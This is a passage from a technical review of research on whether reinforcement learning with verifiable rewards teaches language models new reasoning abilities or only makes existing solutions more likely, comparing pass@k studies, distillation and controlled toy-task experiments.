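Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend running small tests at least ten times, reporting the mean and standard deviation, and releasing the code, prompts and model outputs. The number of problems matters as much as the number of runs. If two models each solve about half the problems on separate tests of equal size, each test needs about 800 problems for a 5-point difference to reach two standard errors. Giving both models the same problems reduces that number, but 30 will rarely be enough.

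To credit a gain to reinforcement learning, a paper needs to test the model immediately before and after that training. Both versions should have the same harness, answer checker and token limit, but each should get the prompt that works best for it. At least one benchmark should be newer than the model's training data. A second model family and a control with random rewards would show whether the result depends on the peculiarities of one base model.

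Outsiders can rarely run such a before-and-after test on a commercial model because they don't have the earlier weights. The developer can still state which version it tested, how many attempts and how much computation it allowed, what the harness did, and whether anyone at the company had seen the problems. An independent group should then repeat the test on the released version.

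## Can trained models solve problems their base models cannot?

Training can raise single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) in two ways. It may make the model reliable on problems that the base model solved only occasionally, which researchers call elicitation, or it may enable the model to solve problems that the base model would not solve even with many attempts, which is capability expansion. Pass@1 can't distinguish between the two, so researchers also compare the trained and base models' pass@k, with $k$ in the hundreds or thousands.

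In a constructed example, a test has two problems, A and B. The base model solves A in 20% of attempts and B in 2%. After training, the model solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. With $k$ attempts per problem, the base model's expected score is $1 - (0.8^k + 0.98^k)/2$ and the trained model's is $(1 - 0.1^k)/2$.

| Attempts per problem | Base model (%) | Trained model (%) |
|---|---|---|
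| 1 | 11.0 | 45.0 |
| 4 | 33.4 | 50.0 |
| 8 | 49.1 | 50.0 |
| 9 | 51.6 | 50.0 |
| 100 | 93.4 | 50.0 |

With one attempt, the trained model's success rate is about four times the base model's, but the base model does better with nine or more. Ordinary RLVR could plausibly produce this result. GRPO needs groups that contain both successes and failures, and a group of eight attempts has about an 83% chance of containing both on problem A but only 15% on problem B. Most updates therefore favour whatever works on A. Because both problems depend on the same weights, the habits that help with A can displace the rare approach that solved B.

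### The crossing curves

Yue and colleagues found curves that cross like this in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. For mathematics, they compared the base models Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-Math-7B with trained versions that other groups had released, including Oat-Zero and DAPO-32B. For programming, they compared two public models, CodeR1 and DeepCoder-14B, with the fine-tuned models their developers had started from. For visual reasoning, they themselves trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on geometry problems.

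Base and trained models got the same prompt, without worked examples, and the same sampling temperature of 0.6. For most tests, the researchers drew between 128 and 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models led at one attempt, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The trained models Oat-Zero and DAPO-32B also lost their initial leads on AIME 2024, which were as large as nearly 30 points.

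The base and trained models solved mostly the same problems. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of LiveCodeBench programming problems, the trained model failed on four that the base model had solved and solved one that the base model had not. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR "does not elicit fundamentally new reasoning patterns". Given the one newly solved problem, "rarely elicits" would be more accurate.

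They also ran their own training, which shows when the loss of coverage begins. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH, then tested the model on 821 other problems from that set and on MATH-500.

| Training step | Training problems, pass@1 (%) | Test problems, pass@1 (%) | Test problems, pass@256 (%) | MATH-500, pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 96.2 |
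| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 95.4 |

At step 150, single-attempt accuracy on the test problems had more than doubled, while pass@256 had fallen by only 0.8 points, or about seven problems. After that, accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the test problems, and pass@256 on the test problems fell by more than 4 points. Much of the drop in pass@256 in this run therefore came while the model was mostly fitting its 2,000 training problems. A larger training set might have delayed the drop.

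The paper's claim that base models overtake trained ones on every benchmark also goes further than its results support. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, three matched or slightly beat the base model's pass@256 on the test problems, and all six beat it on MATH-500. The differences are small, and the base model might still overtake the trained ones with more attempts.

A loss of variety explains part of the narrowing. RLVR tends to lower a model's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens. Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's improved coverage slightly, but coverage stayed below the base model's. Training with 32 attempts per problem instead of 8 also helped a little. A penalty for moving away from the reference model made pass@128 much worse, though it might be expected to preserve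 coverage.

### Lucky guesses

With enough attempts, a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and AIME makes this easy because it allows only 1,000 possible answers. A program that guessed at random 1,024 times would find the answer to a given problem with probability $1 - 0.999^{1024} \approx 0.64$. On average, it would "solve" about 19 of the 30 problems, as many as the trained 7-billion-parameter model did.

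Some of the correct answers counted by pass@1024 on AIME could be guesses, so the reasoning behind them needs checking. Yue and colleagues first removed problems that the base model could occasionally answer without any reasoning. On the 18 that remained, the pass@k curves followed a similar pattern. The researchers then read the successful traces for the hardest of these problems, those with an average accuracy below 5%. Leaving out one unclear case, the base model had a valid trace for five of six, and the trained model for four of six. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had a valid trace for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25.

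Those counts are small, and the readers may have been generous. One of the two base-model traces that the paper prints as correct solves a problem about 900 residents who own various items. It uses the right method but makes two arithmetic errors. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, so the trace reaches the correct answer, 73, partly by luck.

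In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Wen and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the final answer are correct. On this measure, DAPO-32B stayed ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The weak point is that a language model graded the reasoning, and at 1,024 attempts, a problem counts as solved if the grader wrongly accepts even one flawed trace.

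Programming gives cleaner evidence, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. The curves crossed on programming problems too, so lucky guesses can't fully explain the crossing. On AIME, though, it is still unclear how much of the base model's lead at high $k$ comes from valid solutions.

### Were the trained model's solutions already there?

Even if both models solve the same problems, training could have taught a new way to solve them. To test this, Yue and colleagues measured how predictable the trained model's traces are to the base model. They used perplexity. Take a response of $T$ tokens, and let $p_t$ be the probability that the base model gives to token number $t$ after reading the problem and the earlier tokens. The perplexity of the response is then

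$$\text{PPL} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_T}\right)^{1/T}$$

Yue and colleagues took 16 responses from each model to each of two AIME problems and measured their perplexity under the base model. A perplexity of 1 means that the model predicted every token with certainty, and a perplexity of 2 means that its uncertainty at each token was, on average, that of a coin toss. The trained model's responses had about the same perplexity as the base model's more predictable responses. Yue and colleagues infer that the base model was already likely to write the trained model's responses.

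This evidence is weaker than it sounds, both because it covers only two problems and because perplexity is an average over tokens, which can hide a single unlikely step. Suppose a trace of 1,000 tokens depends on one idea, and the base model gives the token that introduces it a probability of one in a million. That token multiplies the perplexity by only $(10^6)^{1/1000} \approx 1.014$, so the trace would look ordinary even though the base model would almost never write it. The test shows that the trained model writes in a style familiar to the base model, but it can't rule out that some key steps are new.

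### A solution that appears once in 1,000 attempts

Pass@k also gives a rare solution the same credit as a common one. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a user has to generate about 1,000 traces and then identify the correct one. Majority voting would not select it. RLVR would rarely learn from it, because a group of 16 attempts would contain it only 1.6% of the time.

If a program can check each attempt, as with unit tests or formal proofs, the base model's wider coverage is useful in practice. Without a checker, a model whose success rate on a problem rises from 0.1% to 50% has gained what most users would call a new ability, although it counts as elicitation by the definition used here. The definition also depends on how many attempts researchers make. A model that solves a problem once in 5,000 attempts on average has an 81% chance of failing all 1,024 attempts in a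 test.

### Solutions gained and lost

*ProRL* (2025), from a team at Nvidia, argued that the crossing curves reflect short training in fields where base models are already strong. The team trained R1-Distill-1.5B for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. To keep the model exploring, they penalised divergence from a reference copy and periodically replaced that copy with the current model. They reported that the trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model failed on every attempt.

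*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested this model and several others with far more attempts, 4,096 or 8,192 per mathematics problem and up to 16,384 on some puzzles. Four of the eight people who wrote *ProRL* also wrote this paper. Because a pass@k curve shows only the net change, the paper separately counts gains (correct answers that only the trained model found) and losses (correct answers that only the base model found).

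| Trained model | Found by both | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo 2 1B, mathematics only | 761 | 83 | 104 |

The trained models could still solve most of the problems their base models could, but they lost more problems than they gained. Some of these gains and losses are due to chance. A model that solves a problem about once in 8,000 attempts may succeed in one test and fail in the next with no change to its weights. Chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, so the difference between them is the evidence that training changed what a model can solve. That difference is large for ProRL and Skywork, but small enough to be due to chance for Phi-4 and OLMo 2.

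Lucky guesses favour the base model in these counts. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 93.3% of the problems within 8,192 attempts and a ProRL model solved 83.3%, a difference of three problems. Random guessing would find almost every AIME answer in that many attempts. The base model also spreads its attempts over more distinct answers, which gives it more chances to hit the right one, with or without good reasoning. Wu and colleagues measured this spread as the entropy of the final answers, and found that it fell from 2.15 to 1.24 on AIME 2024 after ProRL training. Over the same training, average single-attempt accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 54.5% to 65.4%.

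The few gains include graph colouring with 20 vertices and puzzles about patterns in a row of cells, where the base model could already do the separate steps but rarely combined them correctly. In two other puzzle types, the base model showed some competence but often failed to write its answer in the format the checker required, so part of ProRL's apparent expansion comes from better formatting. Wu and colleagues also classify combining known steps as elicitation, but that is a choice of definition, since a person who learns to combine familiar steps into a working method has usually learned something.

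### Reinforcement learning compared with distillation

In tests by Yue and colleagues, a distilled model stayed well ahead of its base model at every number of attempts, but a model trained with RLVR did not. The distilled model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and the RLVR model was Oat-Zero, both trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

In a more controlled comparison, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems in two ways, by fine-tuning on worked solutions and by RLVR with the DAPO algorithm, and gave each resulting model 256 attempts.

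| Benchmark | Base model, pass@256 (%) | Fine-tuned (%) | RLVR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 66.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 50.0 | 63.3 | 56.7 |
| MATH-500 | 96.4 | 99.0 | 95.2 |
| Minerva | 63.2 | 66.9 | 55.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 78.2 | 81.8 | 72.9 |

Across these benchmarks and AMC 2023 combined, fine-tuning gained 101 problems and lost 50, while RLVR gained 48 and lost 112. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the training objective, but the two methods received different information. The problem set, DeepMath-103K, comes with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, so fine-tuning on them is distillation from a much stronger model. RLVR uses only the final answers, so the model must find the solutions itself.

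Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) built *MATH-Beyond*, a benchmark on which every success counts as expansion. They started with 53,682 competition problems and kept those that a distilled 7-billion-parameter model failed in 16 attempts but a stronger model, o4-mini or GPT-5-mini, could solve. They then gave about 20 open models, each with at most 8 billion parameters, 1,024 attempts at each remaining problem, and kept the 181 problems that at least one model never solved. Each trained model is tested only on the problems its own base model failed, and its expansion rate is the share it solves within 1,024 attempts.

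| Trained model | Training | Problems its base model failed | Expansion rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | RLVR | 115 | 5.2 |
| ProRL-1.5B, version 1 | RLVR | 115 | 7.8 |
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | RLVR | 115 | 9.6 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | RLVR | 99 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Distillation | 112 | 58.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 116 | 66.4 |

After extra training, the second version of ProRL solved two more problems than the first. Skywork did much better, solving 21. Its developers had trained it at a higher temperature and adjusted the training to keep its outputs varied, which Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest let it explore more. Skywork was also a larger model, so the cause is uncertain.

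The researchers warn that the RLVR and distillation rows are not directly comparable, because the base models and training data differ. The three smallest RLVR models and Skywork started from models that had already learned from R1's traces, so they may have had less to learn than the pretrained Qwen3 models. The answers are integers, so a model could guess some correctly. And because the benchmark contains only problems that each base model failed, it can't show whether training made a model lose the ability to solve others.

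A gap of this size is still good evidence that small models can learn to solve these problems when shown how. The median problem has a difficulty of only 4 out of 10 on a scale meant to reflect human judgement. RLVR seems to struggle to find a first correct solution, which a teacher model supplies. But the teachers were themselves larger models trained with reinforcement learning, and these experiments don't show how much of their ability came from that training.

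### What changes inside the model

If RLVR mostly makes existing solutions more likely, training on very few problems should be enough to raise scores substantially. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single mathematics problem, and its MATH-500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as with about 1,200 problems. One problem can't teach enough mathematics to explain that gain. But the researchers estimate that only 8.6 points of it went beyond learning the answer format, and this family of models also improves on MATH-500 with random rewards.

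Aayush Karan and Yilun Du got a similar gain without training. Their method, in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), draws traces from the base model in proportion to $p^\alpha$, where $p$ is the probability of the whole trace. With $\alpha = 4$, a trace twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. This favours traces that are probable as a whole, whereas lowering the temperature sharpens each choice of token separately. Since nobody can list all possible traces, the method repeatedly rewrites part of one and uses the probabilities to decide whether to keep the change. It uses several times as many tokens per answer. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it raised the MATH-500 score from about 50% to 75%, close to the 79% that GRPO reached. On this test, then, most of GRPO's gain could be obtained from the base model's own probabilities, with no information about which answers were correct.

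Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, studied how reinforcement learning changes a model's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks this activity into features, many of them interpretable. They trained one autoencoder on the base model and all its later checkpoints together so that they could follow the same feature throughout a run. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an already fine-tuned model, most of the change was in about ten features near the output. The features that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and mathematical formatting.

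Du and colleagues graded answers in two ways to separate reasoning from presentation. Strict grading required the correct answer inside the trained tags, while lenient grading accepted it anywhere. Short training raised the strict score from 5.0% to 17.5%, but the lenient score only from 27.5% to 30.8%. Adding the strengthened features directly to the base model's activity, without changing its weights, had about the same effect. After another 2,000 training steps, the lenient score rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which formatting can't explain.

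They then took 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved after training but got wrong before it when always choosing the most likely token. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the base model solved all 29. This supports elicitation, but the test was easy because GSM8K is school arithmetic and the base model already solved these problems in 23.5% of attempts on average.

On harder problems, training may do more than elicit abilities the base model already has. On GSM8K, putting a few worked examples in the prompt raised the base model's score from 39.6% to 74.8%. Training raised it to 76.0%, so prompting recovered almost all of the gain. On the harder MATH-500, the same kind of prompt raised the score from 36.0% to 45.2%, about a third of the gain from training, which raised it to 61.4%. A better prompt might elicit the rest, but the model may also have learned something new in training.

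The weights also suggest a narrow change. In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) kept only the strongest direction of the change in each weight matrix and discarded the rest every ten steps during training. The reward on the training problems was clearly lower than in ordinary GRPO, but accuracy on the test problems was almost the same. The discarded part seems to have helped the model fit its training problems, much as the late steps did in the run by Yue and colleagues. Models without it usually did worse on general knowledge, instruction following and safety, however. Ye and colleagues take their result as support for the view that RLVR improves sampling. But a simple change to the weights can have large effects on behaviour, so simplicity alone doesn't show that a model has learned nothing new.

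### Small models and short training

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, most of them from the Qwen family or distilled into it. The training runs are also small. The 450-step run by Yue and colleagues used 128 problems per step and eight attempts at each problem, about 460,000 in total. R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million attempts, with a model nearly a hundred times as large.

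It is unclear how scale would change the result. A larger base model solves more hard problems at least occasionally, which gives reinforcement learning more successes to reinforce but also means that more of the eventual gain counts as elicitation. Longer training gives a model more time to find new solutions, but it also gave the small models more time to lose old ones, at least when the training problems stayed the same.

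Nobody outside the developer knows exactly what data a public base model was pretrained on, so even with a perfect measurement of the model, a solution that looks new may have appeared in that data. Controlled experiments avoid this problem by training models on data whose contents the researchers know.

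## When does reinforcement learning teach something new?

Researchers can control what a model has seen before reinforcement learning by inventing a task and generating every problem themselves. They also know how hard each problem is, and a program can often check the reasoning as well as the answer. However, this approach limits them to small models and narrow tasks.

### Training at the edge of what a model can do

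In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained models with 100 million parameters entirely on generated word problems about zoos, schools and film festivals. They measured difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations in a problem's solution. For example, if a zoo has 3 lions and twice as many elephants, counting the animals takes two operations. Pretraining used 10 billion tokens of solved problems with 2 to 10 operations. An attempt counted as correct only if every step and the final answer were right, so lucky guesses could hardly affect pass@128.

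The pretrained model solved nearly all problems with 2 to 10 operations at least once in 128 attempts, some with 11 to 14, and almost none with 15 to 20. The researchers then ran GRPO on about 200,000 problems from one of four ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations.

On problems of 2 to 10 operations, pass@1 rose but pass@128 did not, regardless of the range used in training. On the harder problems, training on 11 to 14 operations also raised pass@128, by as much as 42 points. The improvement extended to problems longer than any in pretraining or reinforcement learning. Training on 17 to 20 operations achieved little because the model almost never succeeded, and GRPO gets no signal from a group of attempts that all fail.

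Zhang and colleagues think this reconciles the studies that disagree about capability expansion. In their view, pretraining covers contest mathematics heavily, so RLVR can add little to pass@k there, while the puzzles that ProRL's model learned to solve were less familiar. This is plausible, but it explains only why pass@k might not rise, and in the experiments by Yue and colleagues it often fell.

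How much the same reinforcement learning adds can also depend on the pretraining before it. When a fifth of the pretraining problems came from the hardest part of the range, reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on the longest problems by more than 22 points. With a larger share of hard problems in pretraining, the final model was better, but reinforcement learning contributed less of its ability.

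A second experiment tested how much a model must already know about a subject before reinforcement learning can help with it. Nearly all the pretraining problems were about zoos, and a few were about schools.

| School problems in pretraining | School problems in reinforcement learning | Result on school problems |
|---|---|---|
| None, or 0.1% with two operations only | 50% | No transfer |
| 1%, two operations only | 50% | Solves problems of up to 20 operations |
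| 1%, two operations only | 0–1% | Little transfer |
| 0.1%, with 2 to 20 operations | None | Substantial transfer |

The paper's claim that about 1% prior exposure is enough comes from the second row. The last row shows that 1% isn't a general threshold, since a tenth as much was enough when the examples covered the full range of difficulty. Even 1% of this corpus is about 100 million tokens, if the percentage refers to tokens. The safer conclusion is that the model needed to know a subject's basic vocabulary and operations, and could then apply longer reasoning learned elsewhere.

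Zhang and colleagues also divided a fixed amount of computation between reinforcement learning and mid-training, in which the model imitated worked solutions to problems of mostly 11 to 14 operations. Using 20% of the computation for reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1 on problems of that length, and using 80% gave the best pass@1 on longer ones. In the paper's main comparison, the combination beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points on the longest problems. But with more computation, reinforcement learning alone reached the highest pass@128 on those problems. In this setting, worked solutions reduced the computation needed for learning, but the model could learn to solve longer problems without them.

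### Choosing between known strategies

A model may know several ways to solve a problem but choose badly among them. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) studied this with arithmetic modulo 11, where only the remainder after division by 11 counts. The prompt gives each number a random new name so the model can't rely on familiar sums.

Half the problems give a starting number and a series of steps, and ask for the result. The others give the result and ask for the start. Suppose that multiplying an unknown number by 4 and adding 3 gives 5, in arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by 11. The backward strategy undoes the steps. Subtracting 3 from 5 gives 2, and dividing by 4 gives 6, because $4 \times 6 = 24$, which leaves a remainder of 2. The forward strategy carries the unknown through the steps and requires solving $4x + 3 = 5$. When the start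 is known, the forward strategy is easier, and the backward strategy leads to an equation.

The researchers fine-tuned three versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,048 solved problems with two to five steps. One version was trained on only forward solutions, one on only backward solutions, and one on a random mixture. Each then solved about 80% of new problems of that length. The researchers next trained all three with reinforcement learning, rewarding only the final answer. The table gives single-attempt accuracy on problems with six to nine steps.

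| Strategies taught | Question | Before RL (%) | After RL on 2–5 steps (%) | After RL on 6–9 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Find the result | 97.1 | 91.7 | 99.3 |
| Forward | Find the start | 10.7 | 9.3 | 11.0 |
| Backward | Find the result | 11.9 | 10.1 | 11.6 |
| Backward | Find the start | 38.9 | 25.6 | 96.0 |
| Both | Find the result | 64.3 | 91.5 | 97.1 |
| Both | Find the start | 27.1 | 32.2 | 94.1 |

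Overall, the model with both strategies reached 95.7%, while the forward model reached only 58.3% and the backward model 50.8%. The single-strategy models levelled off because each mastered one kind of question but scored little better on the other than the 9.1% expected from random guessing among 11 answers.

The model that knew both strategies initially chose between them at random. Within about 40 training steps, it learned to match the strategy to the question, which the researchers call strategy selection. It got better at executing the strategies more slowly, and only when the training problems were longer than those in fine-tuning. With reinforcement learning on short problems, the model learned selection but did not get better at execution, so its accuracy rose sharply for finding results and very little for finding starts.

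When the researchers made 90% of the training problems require a result, the share of forward traces rose to match. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest that backtracking may similarly grow in models such as R1-Zero because the training problems reward a habit the models already have.

Neither single-strategy model developed the missing strategy, probably because most of their successes were lucky guesses, and reinforcing a lucky guess doesn't improve later attempts. A lack of reward doesn't explain the failure, since at a success rate of 11%, a group of eight attempts contains at least one success about 60% of the time.

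This is fairly weak evidence that reinforcement learning can never produce a new strategy. The runs lasted at most 1,000 steps on 1,024 problems and penalized moving away from the fine-tuned model. The original Qwen model had also presumably seen equations solved in both directions, so 20 passes through examples in one style may have suppressed the other strategy. Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite ProRL as a sign that longer training on hard problems may produce new strategies.

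### Combining known skills

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. They wrote 25 functions that transform a string, for instance by removing repeated letters, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict what each function does without seeing its definition. Then they trained the model with GRPO on problems built from some of the functions and tested it on combinations of the others.

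Training on single functions raised the model's accuracy on them to about 90%, but its accuracy on chains of two stayed below 25%. If it had applied each function in a chain correctly 90% of the time, it would have solved 81% of the chains. Most of the shortfall therefore probably came from chaining the functions, although an unusual input string may also have made the second function harder to apply.

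Reinforcement learning on two-function chains raised accuracy on three-function chains from 5% to about 30%, and on four-function chains from 1% to 15%. Fine-tuning on correct traces for the same two-function problems produced almost none of this improvement. Yuan and colleagues also report gains in pass@k on problems where the starting model's pass@k was near zero, as would be expected if reinforcement learning expanded the model's capabilities.

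Krishnamurthy and colleagues got a different result with chains of their arithmetic problems, in which the answer to one part goes into the next. When the fine-tuning data included two-part chains, reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts helped substantially. Without those examples, reinforcement learning gave no improvement, although the model could solve the parts separately. The researchers acknowledge that this is in tension with the earlier study.

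The two experiments differ in how far the training problems were from what the starting model could already do. Yuan and colleagues trained on the shortest possible chains, and their starting model already solved a few longer ones. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with chains of three or more parts and used a smaller model that had seen no chains in fine-tuning. Their setup resembles the jump to 17 operations that failed in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Reinforcement learning on two-part chains, with no chains in the fine-tuning data, would test whether this difference explains the results, but *Select and Improve* doesn't report such a run.

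Training on skills separately seems to be a poor way to teach models to combine them. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) took pairs of mathematical skills and trained models on each skill separately. Accuracy on the individual skills often exceeded 69%, but the models almost always failed on problems that needed both. The models also scored near zero in most settings that required a different kind of solution. Yuan and colleagues attribute the failure to combine skills to the training data, which never rewarded combining them.

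*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared training on single-skill problems with training on composed problems. The tasks involve data structures, the arrangements in which programs store information. A single-skill problem might ask the model to insert one number into a list, and a composed problem might ask for a series of insertions and deletions. Training on single-skill problems gave little or no gain on composed ones, while training on composed problems improved accuracy on those and generally preserved or improved accuracy on single-skill problems.

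The researchers explain part of this difference with a bound on the chance of failing a composed task:

$$\Pr[\text{failure}] \le C\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate on single operations, and $C$ measures how much more often situations arise in the composed task than in single-operation training. For a task with $T$ operations, $C$ is normally at least $T$, so a 1% error rate and 30 operations give a bound of at least 30%. If the composed task often leads to situations that were rare in training, $C$ is larger and low error on single operations guarantees even less.

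The gap was widest when a task split into branches and later combined their results. Models made few mistakes on the separate operations, but as the whole task grew longer, the accuracy of the model trained only on those operations soon fell to almost zero. Training on composed problems helped much more, though accuracy still dropped sharply with length. This supports Yuan and colleagues, since the models learned from composed problems without first seeing worked examples of them in the experiment. But He and colleagues started from general-purpose models, whose earlier training probably included similar sequences of operations.

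Combining skills can mean chaining more steps or arranging a fixed number of steps in a new way. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) separates the two using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 8, 2 and 5 and a target of 9, one answer is $8/2 + 5$.

Park and colleagues removed every puzzle built on the pattern $A/B + C$, including its four-number extensions, from the training data. After GRPO training on the other three- and four-number puzzles, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to use the missing patterns. The base model could already write such expressions, but very rarely for the right puzzle, even with 512 times as many attempts as usual. In this case, reinforcement learning taught the model when to use a pattern it could already produce. Park and colleagues say their results fit either side of the debate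 about elicitation.

Some arrangements were much harder than others. For four-number expressions with division as the main operation, the 1.5-billion-parameter model was right 88% of the time when it used a pattern with two numbers on each side of the main division sign. That fell to 77% with three numbers before it and 61% with three after it, as in $A/(B - C/D)$. A model writes from left to right, so in the last case it has to write the main division sign before it has written the three-number part. The difference was smaller in larger models.

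### Help from partial rewards and teachers

All these methods need some successful attempts to reinforce. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tried a family of programming problems that the starting model never solved. Their benchmark, DELTA, includes puzzles adapted from Manufactoria, a 2010 game about building factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for the puzzles, so no model could have trained on solutions written in it. In one family, the program must accept only tapes that contain a given colour pattern.

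Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test problems in that family with 128 attempts at each. GRPO made no progress when it rewarded only fully correct programs, so Sun and colleagues first rewarded the share of test cases that a program passed. Progress levelled off after about 100 steps with almost no fully correct programs, but the model was now close enough to find a few. They then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

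The model may have had some correct programs to learn from during the long plateau. Each step used 48 problems with 16 attempts at each, or 768 attempts, so even a success rate of 0.1% would have produced about 350 correct programs over 450 steps.

This is the clearest case of capability expansion among these studies, though the problem family is narrow. One method solves every problem in it, so learning that method can raise the score from zero to 100%. Recognising a pattern in a sequence is also a standard exercise in computer science, and the model may have already learned the idea in another notation. In other DELTA tests, trained models improved on harder problems of the same kind and on combinations of skills, but they still did poorly when a problem needed a qualitatively different solution.

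Boundary-aware curriculum training, a method from June 2026, raised pass@256 by 9.8 points using a few traces from a teacher model. This is a gain in coverage, but some of the gain may be distillation, because a teacher's trace can contain the idea the model was missing.

A model trained with partial rewards can still discover a solution, if discovery means finding one that nobody supplied. The share of tests passed indicates which of two failed programs is closer to working, but the model still has to write a program that passes them all. Teacher traces are different because they can include the solution. Both kinds of help can still produce capability expansion as defined earlier.

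Rewards for individual reasoning steps fall somewhere between the two. Zhang and colleagues rewarded each step that matched the known solution, and pass@1 on their longest problems rose by 4 to 5 points. The model never saw the solution during this training, but calculating the reward required it, so the same method can't be used on an unsolved research problem.

### From toy tasks to large models

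The models in these experiments have between 100 million and 8 billion parameters, and the exact thresholds probably won't apply to much larger ones. A large model has been trained on the basics of almost every subject, so it may rarely lack the prior exposure that the toy models needed. Its edge of competence is much harder to locate, because outsiders don't know what its pretraining covered.

The balance between stages can also differ enormously. Zhang and colleagues estimate the cost of reinforcement learning, in equivalent pretraining tokens, as

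$$T_{\text{RL}} \approx \tfrac{5}{3} N r L$$

for $N$ problems, $r$ attempts at each and $L$ tokens per attempt. Their main runs had about 205,000 problems, six attempts and 2,048 tokens, which comes to 4.2 billion tokens, or 42% of pretraining. If R1-Zero's 5.3 million or so attempts averaged 10,000 tokens, the same formula gives 88 billion, or 0.6% of its base model's pretraining. The toy experiments therefore gave reinforcement learning a far larger share of the work than R1-Zero's recipe did. Later commercial models may be closer to the toy ratio, but their developers rarely publish the figures.

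Two small checks on more realistic tasks are consistent with the toy results. In a study by He and colleagues, training on requests that need one software tool transferred poorly to requests that need several, while training on requests that need several worked for both. Park and colleagues examined a 32-billion-parameter model that writes formal proofs. Two-part proofs with most of the work in the second part made up 35% of its fine-tuning data but 29% of its output after reinforcement learning. They had to use the fine-tuning data as a stand-in for the model's output before reinforcement learning, so the cause of the shift is uncertain.

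The practical advice is easier to apply elsewhere than the numbers. Zhang and colleagues recommend training on problems that a model usually fails but sometimes solves, and choosing new ones as it improves. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, make harder problems by joining existing ones whose answers a program can check. Both approaches keep the problems hard but sometimes solvable, whereas a fixed set gradually becomes too easy to teach the model much.

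## What does more computation at answer time buy?

Users can raise a model's accuracy without retraining it by letting it write a longer trace or make many attempts. Many attempts help only if there is a way to choose which answer to keep. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 30% of attempts and gives one particular wrong answer in 40%. At least one of five independent attempts is correct with probability $1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$, so a program that can check answers raises the success rate from 30% to about 83%. A majority vote, which keeps the most frequent answer, would almost always return the common wrong answer given enough attempts.

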